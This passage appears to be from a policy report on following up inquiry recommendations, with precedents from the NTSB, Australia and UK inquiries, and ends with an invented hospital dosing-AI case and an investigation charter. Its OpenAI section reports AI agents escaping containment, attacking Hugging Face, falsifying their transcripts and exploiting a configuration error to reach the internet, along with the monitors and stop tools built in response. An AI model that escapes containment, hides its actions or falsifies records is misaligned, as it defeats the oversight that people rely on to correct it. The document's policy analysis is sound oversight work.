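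Nobody can separate the effect of the grades from that of the election. The election probably provided the votes to act on the commissioners' list of what was still undone. Without that list, a new majority might have had to hold another inquiry to produce one.

The commissioners had the least success in changing Congress itself. They had counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over homeland security and asked Congress to give the work to far fewer. Ten years later, former commissioners counted 92. Committee chairs would have had to vote to give up their own power, and a bad grade gave them little reason to do so.

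A report card also measures only whether the government followed the advice. If Posner was right that some of the 9/11 Commission's proposals were mistaken, a high grade for those would have meant that the government had adopted bad advice. The commissioners had a stake in the success of their own recommendations, so somebody else should judge whether the changes worked.

### Australia's scheduled reviews

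In 2004 the former diplomat Philip Flood examined Australia's intelligence agencies after their errors over Iraq's weapons. The government accepted most of the changes he proposed. He also suggested an outside review of the agencies every five to seven years. Reviews followed in 2011, 2017 and 2024, under governments of both main parties.

Scheduled reviews don't need a scandal or a campaign to trigger them. They can also examine whether an earlier reform still works, which most inquiries never get to do. The 2017 reviewers, Michael L'Estrange and Stephen Merchant, proposed an Office of National Intelligence to lead the agencies, and it opened in 2018. The government then asked the 2024 reviewers, Heather Smith and Richard Maude, to consider how the 2017 changes had turned out. An agency head who expects a follow-up review has a reason to keep records of what changed and why.

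Regular reviews can still repeat advice that nobody follows. L'Estrange and Merchant wanted Parliament's intelligence committee and the independent inspector-general to oversee all ten intelligence agencies. Eight years later, the government was still trying to pass the law this required. The government also appoints the reviewers, who are mostly former senior officials, and the public sees only an unclassified version of their reports. Like Butler's committee, such reviews are probably better suited to technical improvements than to questions about ministers.

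Six or seven years is too long to wait in AI, where companies replace their models within months. A reviewer could return after six months to check whether a company had made a recommended change, and again after the company releases its next major model, its first real chance to abandon the change.

### Tracked replies

When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all. The reply must include a timetable if the department agrees and reasons if it refuses.

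The board then publishes a status for each recommendation. "Open, acceptable response" means the recipient has a reasonable plan but hasn't finished. "Open, unacceptable response" means the recipient is refusing, moving too slowly or planning something inadequate. When the board closes a recommendation, it records whether the recipient did what it asked, found an acceptable alternative or failed to act. The board's staff classify the replies, so an agency can't declare its own work complete.

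Over its history, the board has judged that recipients acted acceptably on a little over 80% of its recommendations. That is far above the record of most inquiries in this field, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the board's recommendations are for one specific change to an aircraft part or a procedure, which is easier than reforming an intelligence agency. The rate also counts changes as successes however long they took, including one that took 50 years. In 1970, the board first called for automatic systems to stop trains before they collide. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

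Tracking has less effect on private companies. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but Tesla still hadn't formally done so 881 days later, when the board's chairman complained at a public meeting. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention, but only after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which, unlike the board, can order recalls.

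### The Washington midair collision

The collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025 is a current test of the board's methods. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The board had recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never adopted the rule.

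The board's investigators simulated what would have happened before the collision with the missing equipment in use, and found that the airliner's crew would have received alerts 59 and 35 seconds before impact. In January 2026 the board finished its investigation and made 50 recommendations, including that civilian and military aircraft carry ADS-B In wherever they must broadcast their position.

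Congress produced two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act focused on the equipment, while the House's ALERT Act covered more of the NTSB's recommendations but left gaps. In February the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that it could not support their bill as introduced, and published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its recommendations. It then met the sponsors and gave them technical help. They had rewritten the bill by 25 March, and the board agreed in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the required actions, once completed, would address its recommendations.

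A commission that had closed in January could not have done this. Its members might have objected as private citizens, but they would have had no staff to compare each clause with the evidence. Because the board was permanent, it had a second chance to influence the outcome while legislators were weakening the advice.

It still couldn't make Congress act quickly. In July the board's chair complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that Congress had left for its summer recess without a final bill and that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed. The House and Senate agreed in November on rules for civilian aircraft, then spent several more weeks on the rules for military aircraft. On 7 December the leaders of the relevant committees announced a compromise, which keeps the ROTOR Act's name. The compromise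 was not yet law, but ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that the leaders expected to attach it to a large year-end package, with a vote likely that week.

*Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agreement sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In. If aircraft owners meet it, the change will have come 23 years after the board first recommended it. For most of that time, the board's tracking kept the idea available but didn't get it adopted. That changed because 67 people died and their relatives lobbied Congress, many of them travelling to the Capitol repeatedly.

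The bill also included a way to check one of its main reforms. The armed forces had used an exemption for sensitive missions to fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position, even on routine flights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) explains that the FAA would have a year to rewrite its rules and would then have to review the exceptions annually. Congress's auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, and the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's supervision. This is better than checking whether the FAA issued a new rule, because the auditors would find out whether the flights had changed.

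### Parliament's attempt to keep watch

Most British inquiries leave nobody in place to follow up on their recommendations, as the board did in February. *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust*, published in September 2024 by a House of Lords committee on statutory inquiries, criticised this gap and recommended a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament to monitor whether governments carried out the recommendations they had accepted. Such a committee could question a minister every year about an unfinished recommendation, even if the minister who accepted it had left.

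In its February 2025 reply, the government agreed that it should be more open about its progress but said that a new committee was a matter for Parliament. Later that month, in its response to the Grenfell inquiry, it promised a public record of the recommendations inquiries had made since 2024 and what it had done about them. The Grenfell inquiry had asked for more than this. It wanted a legal duty to keep such a record, which would also include recommendations from coroners and parliamentary committees, and an annual report to Parliament.

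The record should make it harder for the government to lose track of a recommendation, as it did with the coroner's advice after the Lakanal House fire. But departments report their own progress, and a department can write "work is under way" for years without saying anything false, so someone outside government still needs to check the reports.

A chair can also keep an inquiry open after publishing its main report. Under British law, a statutory inquiry normally ends when its chair tells the minister that the work is complete. Sir Brian Langstaff published the main report of the inquiry into contaminated blood in May 2024 but did not close the inquiry. A year later he held hearings on the slow payment of compensation, questioned the responsible minister and published another report, and the government agreed to several changes. This worked because Langstaff still had legal powers, a staff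 and the victims' trust. Following up every recommendation this way would be expensive, but an inquiry could do it for the two or three that matter most.

### What holds a company to its promises

A company can respond to a failure much faster than a legislature, but it can also reverse that response without a vote. In other industries, governments have tried to prevent this by turning companies' promises into legal orders. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission settled privacy charges against Facebook with an order that required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were operating effectively. Facebook had known since 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. After journalists exposed the full extent of this in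 2018, the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order.

The order made it possible to punish Facebook, which a voluntary promise wouldn't have done. But the assessments, though they took place on schedule, didn't alert the commission to the problem in time. An AI company's assessor would likewise need to test the safeguards and examine incidents, instead of relying mainly on the company's description of its controls.

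### OpenAI's promises since July

OpenAI's August 2026 plan, written after its agents attacked Hugging Face, details the measures the company intended to take. But OpenAI described many of them as still in development and set no completion dates, so outsiders can't tell whether any are late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought the plan contained some good practical measures but little deep reflection on the underlying problem.

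The company has since reported progress on several of them. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool released on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI work. The tool appears to fulfil a promise to build a quick way to halt tests. On 18 November the company described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarised in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

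| What OpenAI promised in August | What it has since reported |
|---|---|
| Isolate research models more strictly | It trains them without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out |
| Monitor research work as well as coding | Monitors cover all activity by its most capable research models |
| Build a way to stop tests quickly | Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction |
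| Set clearer rules for handling incidents | Staff can propose incidents for publication, and disagreements go to its Safety Advisory Group |

The new safeguards have been tested once, in September, when OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the gap. Containment had failed again, but the monitoring worked, and the pause was much longer than in July, when OpenAI resumed testing after two days. If the account is complete, this is the best sign so far that the company's response has improved. An outside investigator could check it by comparing the time of the first alert with the time of the pause.

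OpenAI has also become more open about smaller incidents. On 16 September, less than two weeks after the reports about the German wiki, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six accounts of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for raising such problems. Outsiders can count the reports OpenAI publishes, but because the framework is voluntary, they can't tell how many incidents staff raised that the company decided not to publish. Publishing that number, without the details, would help.

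According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. Accepting that burden is a reason to take OpenAI's commitment seriously, but it also gives a future manager a reason to cut back when a rival is ahead and the events of July have been forgotten. OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety framework at the time, and it could change the framework again.

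Outside checks have grown as well. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication, all of which caused difficulty in or after the August investigation. The assessors could confirm much more than a reader of OpenAI's announcements can, though OpenAI chose them. By early December they had worked under this arrangement for only about three weeks, and the public was still relying mainly on OpenAI to know whether the barriers and monitors work as described.

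California wants a court to decide the question. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reported the state's allegation that agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

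If California wins an injunction, a judge could set deadlines for OpenAI, require proof that it had met them and punish it for missing any. The lawsuit could also force OpenAI to produce internal records that show what it did after July. But a company that can be sued over its safety claims may make fewer or vaguer ones. Legislators could avoid that by imposing the same requirements on every developer, whatever it has promised.

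OpenAI says it would welcome some rules of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any advanced reward-based training run, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set safety and security requirements. A law could make the measures OpenAI says it already follows a minimum for the industry, so that the company could no longer decide alone to drop one to save computing power.

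## A worked design for one AI failure

The failure in this section and all its numbers are invented. Suppose 120 hospitals in California use a software tool that advises staff on medication doses. A vendor sells the tool, which runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. One Monday the developer updates the model. Over the next nine days, staff at 40 of the hospitals follow the tool's advice and give some patients far too much of a drug. Four patients die and 57 are seriously injured. On the ninth day, two pharmacists at different hospitals compare notes and alert the vendor, which switches the tool back to the old model.

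The developer blames the vendor for not testing the tool with the new model. The vendor replies that it had two days' notice of the update. The hospitals blame both companies, which answer that doctors and nurses are supposed to check every dose.

### Who must report the errors

Nobody can investigate until someone with the power to do so hears about the errors. Three sets of AI rules might require a report.

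| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" |
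| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same, with 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Status in early December 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | In use | In force since January 2026 |
| Would it cover the dosing errors? | Mostly not | Yes, if the hospitals were in the EU | No |

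SB 53 counts certain deceptive behaviour by a model even if it injures nobody. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the other three kinds of incident require actual harm:

- A death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.
- A death or injury after the developer loses control of a model.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk".

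The dosing errors fit none of these. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it; it was doing the job the hospitals had given it, but badly. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also limits them to a few causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Dosing errors aren't among those causes, so the developer would probably have no duty to report them even if 60 patients had died.

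California's hospitals must also tell the state health department about a death or serious disability from a medication error, normally within five days. But 40 hospitals would each send their own reports, and some might not mention the tool. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether one model's failure in many places is one incident or many. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires reports from medical device makers, but it doesn't treat all software that advises doctors as a device.

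### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack had caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, so only the rule on deception could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

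The exclusion looks narrower than that. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The state could still have decided that any deception didn't raise the risk of catastrophe enough to meet the threshold. But Snow testified 16 days before the METR and Redwood researchers reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so the state was judging the incident without some of the most relevant evidence. The threshold did not require OpenAI to supply it.

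In September the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told officials to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like the summer's to the definition. The officials' November recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

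None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants "full incident reporting" in law. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, although a two-thirds vote can make one take effect sooner.

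The threshold matters beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same gap.

### What would change in Europe

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In practice, this also delays the duty to report serious incidents. That duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the one that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as delayed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which the delayed chapter defines.

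For a dosing tool, the delay matters less than it seems, because such a tool would normally be a medical device in Europe. The AI Act leaves the reporting of injuries from medical devices to older rules, which already require the manufacturer to report a death within 10 days.

The code of practice matters more here because it applies to the developer of the underlying model. Developers can sign the code to show they meet the Act's requirements for the most capable models. A signatory sends a first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The EU did not postpone these requirements, and ComplexDiscovery confirms that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, kept its full enforcement role from 2 August 2026.

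The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that sincerely blames the vendor might report late. The two companies would also answer to different authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Here the vendor is a separate company, so a national authority would supervise the tool.

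### Better reporting rules

OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as harm.
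2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify which AI agents were responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, legal promises that candid reporting will not be used against whoever reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

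The first two would have made the rules cover the Hugging Face attack. In the hospital case, near-miss reports could have saved lives. Suppose pharmacists at several hospitals each caught a wrong dose in the first two days. If they had all reported to the same place, someone might have noticed the pattern a week earlier. But GovAI's brief is mainly about developers, and these early signs were in hospitals.

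The research in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* helps with this. Wei and Heim describe seven choices that a designer has to make:

| Choice | A reasonable answer for dosing tools |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and accountability, in separate systems |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies and hospitals to a regulator; staff to a body that can't punish them |
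| Type of incident | Safety, with security flaws going to a separate channel |
| How far the danger has to go | Actual harm and near misses |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for serious harm, voluntary for near misses |
| Anonymity | Companies named, staff confidential |
| What happens next | Investigation of serious cases, with warnings to everyone who uses the model |

Wei and Heim find that systems with both purposes are rare because the purposes call for opposite designs, which supports using separate systems even though they may look wasteful. Pilots, for example, are reluctant to report mistakes to their own regulator. Wei and Heim also find that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulators themselves look bad.

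A reporting system may need to draw on many sources. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government agencies all contribute reports on pesticides, because no single group sees all the harm. A dosing model could reach patients through dozens of products, so a system that took reports only from the model's developer would miss a lot of the harm.

Parts of this already exist. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which could start asking whether an AI tool was involved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among several leading AI developers to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. An ordinary dosing error doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

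### The charter

The charter assumes California has passed a law letting the state's chief justice start an inquiry when the same AI system contributes to deaths at more than one hospital. Much of the charter could work without that law. Day 1 is the day the vendor switches back to the old model.

| Step | When | Possible now | What needs new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Day 1 | Companies and hospitals can put it in their contracts | An order that binds all of them |
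| Appoint the panel and set its terms | By day 10 | A regulator or the companies can appoint one | A trigger and appointment rules that none of them controls |
| Get access | From day 10 | By agreement | Subpoenas and a right to run the model |
| Interview staff | Days 15 to 120 | Employers can promise not to punish candour | Protection in court |
| Warn other users | By day 30 | Yes | Nothing |
| Compare hospitals | Months 2 to 6 | Yes, with willing hospitals | Power over unwilling ones |
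| Invite replies | Months 7 and 8 | Yes | Nothing |
| Publish | Month 9 | Yes | A duty to answer the confidential annex |
| Assign repairs | Month 9 | Yes | Enforceable deadlines |
| Check the repairs | Years 1 and 3 | By contract | A right to return without permission |

### Preserving the evidence (day 1)

The chief justice orders the developer, the vendor and all 120 hospitals to stop deleting relevant records. They must keep both versions of the model, the vendor's code, each hospital's settings, the logs and the internal messages about the update. Airlines already have to preserve wreckage and recordings for the NTSB.

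Under a related rule in the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the failure's cause. But hospitals can't leave a dangerous tool running, so the vendor should copy the system before changing anything.

People who prefer investigation by agreement would trust each company to decide what to keep. That is cheaper and leaves fewer copies of patients' records, but a company that is sure the fault lies elsewhere may in good faith discard the file that investigators need.

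### Appointing the panel (by day 10)

The chief justice appoints five people: a retired judge as chair, a hospital pharmacist, an engineer who has tested AI models, an accident investigator and a patients' representative. Nobody who has worked for the developer, the vendor or an affected hospital in the past three years can serve. The precedent for this rule is the 9/11 Commission's ban on serving officials. The inquiry is triggered automatically to avoid the situation in Israel, which still has no inquiry into the attack of 7 October.

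The terms of reference contain five questions:

1. What did the tool advise during the nine days, and which patients did it harm?
2. What did the update change, who tested it and who approved its release?
3. Who saw warning signs, and why did the tool stay in use?
4. Why did 80 hospitals with the same tool avoid serious harm?
5. What would prevent a similar failure with the next model?

The panel can criticise anyone's decisions, including those of executives and regulators, but leaves legal liability to the courts.

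Supporters of a permanent board would skip this step, because their investigators would already be at work. That saves ten days, but the state has to pay for the board even in years with little to investigate. Supporters of a public commission might also want it to consider whether hospitals should use such tools at all. The public may well want an answer, but a broader task takes longer, and Tama found that commissions with narrow tasks achieved more.

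### Getting access (from day 10)

The panel asks for evidence first and issues a subpoena if a party refuses or takes more than a week to reply. The financial crisis inquiry is the precedent for subpoenaing private firms. The panel can also run both versions of the model, which the METR and Redwood team couldn't do with OpenAI's research model.

Supporters of negotiation argue that engineers may say more when lawyers aren't checking every document. Negotiation is harder with several parties, because a single refusal leaves a gap in the evidence, and a party that expects to look bad has the strongest reason to refuse.

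### Interviewing staff (days 15 to 120)

Nurses, pharmacists and engineers speak to the panel in private. Courts and employers cannot use their statements against them unless they lied to the panel or meant to harm someone. Statements made to England's health safety investigators have similar protection. Courts and regulators keep access to the logs and documents, so families can still sue.

Existing law protects some of these people better than others. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law mainly covers employees who manage the gravest risks at the most advanced developers. Another California law protects hospital staff who report unsafe care. The vendor's engineers have to rely on general employment law, which protects them if they report what they reasonably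 believe to be a legal violation, though the vendor could promise them more protection in writing at any time.

Supporters of a public commission would question witnesses on oath and in public, as the Robodebt inquiry did. Families could then hear the answers, but a nurse who gave a fatal dose might follow a lawyer's advice and say little. The charter uses private interviews for front-line staff and public hearings for the executives who approved the update or decided how to test it.

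### Warning other hospitals (by day 30)

By the end of the first month, the panel notices that most of the wrong doses were about 2.2 times the correct dose. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the tool may be confusing the two units. The panel hasn't proved this, but it tells every hospital to check that patients' weights reach its dosing software with a unit attached. The NTSB's urgent recommendations are the precedent for this kind of warning, which a regulator or a company could issue without a new law.

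It is harder to decide whether hospitals should switch off other vendors' tools that use the new model. Suppose those tools would cause 20 more serious injuries a month than they prevent if they have the same fault, and would prevent four a month if they don't. If *p* is the probability that they have the fault, leaving them on causes 20*p* injuries a month on average and prevents 4(1 − *p*). Switching them off is safer when *p* is above one in six, or about 17%, so the panel should not wait until it is nearly certain that they have the fault.

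An early warning can be wrong, and hospitals may then ignore the next one, so the panel should publish its estimate of *p* and withdraw the warning promptly if the evidence changes. Hospitals lose little by checking for missing units, even if the theory turns out to be wrong.

### Comparing the hospitals (months 2 to 6)

This step addresses Jervis's complaint that inquiries study only failures. The panel finds that some hospitals use an older software link between the patient records and the tool.

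| | Harmful errors | No harmful errors | Share with harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older link | 36 | 12 | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Newer link | 4 | 68 | 4 of 72 (6%) |

The older link looks important because it sends a patient's weight in pounds but leaves out the unit. At the other four hospitals with harmful errors, staff had typed in some weights without a unit.

The panel then runs 10,000 old patient records through each combination of model and link. Volvo did something similar after the Uber crash, when it simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on.

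| Harmful recommendations per 10,000 records | Older link | Newer link |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 2 |
| New model | 240 | 2 |

The old model usually inferred from the rest of the record that the weight was in pounds, but the new one treated the number as kilograms. A patient weighing 154 pounds (70 kilograms) therefore got a dose for someone weighing 154 kilograms. The update was safe with the newer link, and the older link was safe with the old model, so each company could sincerely say its own product had passed its tests.

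*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates system factors (which come from how developers build an AI system), contextual factors (such as poor information) and cognitive errors (where the system misunderstands something or decides badly). Here the update was the system factor, the missing unit was the contextual factor and the misread weight was the cognitive error. Separating them stops the panel from naming the misread weight as "the cause" and ignoring the decisions behind it.

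The hospitals also contributed to the harm. Among the 48 with the older link, harmful errors occurred at five of the 16 that had a pharmacist check every dose at night and at 31 of the 32 that did not. The hospitals that avoided harm had near misses, and their pharmacists can explain how they spotted the wrong doses.

Sceptics would insist on this step even if it delayed the report. A company trying to restore its service, or a commission under pressure to publish, might prefer to stop after the reruns. That would save perhaps two months but miss the night checks, because reruns test only the software. The step also burdens the 80 hospitals without serious harm, which have to open their records and may have to admit some near misses.

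### Inviting replies (months 7 and 8)

The panel sends the technical findings to all the parties at once, so that each can correct mistakes about how the products work together. It sends draft criticism, with the evidence behind it, only to the person or organisation concerned. Recipients have 30 days to respond, and the chair can give more time only to those with a lot to answer. The charter sets this deadline to avoid the kind of delay seen in the Chilcot inquiry, which had no firm deadline.

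Under an agreed investigation, the developer might also comment on the report's tone and emphasis, as OpenAI did in August. This may make a company more willing to invite investigators again, but readers can't tell what its comments softened. The panel in this design accepts corrections of fact and publishes any reply it rejects. Some supporters of a public commission would also show the draft to bereaved families. Families may notice errors about a patient's care, but showing the draft to more people makes leaks more likely.

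### Publishing the report (month 9)

The panel publishes its findings, the test results and a timeline, without needing a unanimous vote on the facts. A confidential annex holds patients' details and any real trade secrets. If a company objects to publishing a passage, a judge decides within 14 days. The Robodebt commission reported within 11 months, so nine months is ambitious but possible for a narrower case.

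The annex should be short, because little about a mistaken unit would help an attacker. It goes to the FDA, the state health department and other developers of medical models. Each recipient must reply, a requirement added because the Justice Department left its copy of the Senate's CIA study unopened.

SB 53 gives the public much less information. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the governor and legislators may receive versions without the details that companies call trade secrets. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will combine incidents and remove names, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out which product had failed.

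A permanent board modeled on the NTSB would publish much of the evidence months before its conclusions. Hospitals could learn from it sooner, but lawyers and journalists would start assigning blame before anyone finished the comparison.

### Assigning the repairs (month 9)

Each recommendation has an owner, a deadline and a test that someone else can repeat. The NTSB's tracked replies are the closest precedent, although the tests go further. The panel makes only four recommendations:

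| Recommendation | Owner | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to advise on a dose if the weight has no unit | Vendor | 30 days | Send 10,000 records without units and count how many get a dose |
| Give 30 days' notice of an update to a model used for dosing, and keep the old version available | Developer | 90 days | Check dates and availability at the next two updates |
| Try each update at five hospitals for two weeks before the rest receive it | Vendor and hospitals | 6 months | Put a known fault into a simulated update and see whether the trial catches it |
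| Have a pharmacist check high-risk doses at night | Hospitals | 12 months | Plant wrong doses in training records and count how many staff stop |

Betts would ask what new errors these repairs might cause. A refusal could delay an urgent dose, so the vendor should also measure how long staff take to add the missing unit. Smaller hospitals may struggle to pay for night pharmacists but could share one by video. Supporters of agreement would leave the deadlines voluntary, so companies could change a bad plan quickly but could also drop a good one. A regulator that already licenses the tool could make the deadlines binding for the vendor, but binding the developer would probably take a new law.

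### Checking after one and three years

Outside reviewers return after one year and again after three to repeat the four tests. By the three-year review, the developer will have replaced the model several times and many of the staff will have left. Australia's scheduled reviews of its intelligence agencies are the precedent. At each review, the reviewers test whatever model the hospitals are then using and look for new harm caused by the repairs.

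California is creating a pool of possible reviewers. By 1 May 2027 the state must publish criteria for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems for safety. A separate law will create a register of AI auditors. But Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. The vendor and hospitals could put the two checks into their next contract without waiting for the legislature, but the developer might refuse.

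A one-off commission would have closed before either visit, so its supporters would need to give another body the job and the money in advance. A permanent board could send its own staff, but they might be reluctant to criticize the board's advice. The charter therefore gives the reviews to people who had no part in the original investigation. They would need time to learn the case but could more easily report that a recommendation had been a mistake.
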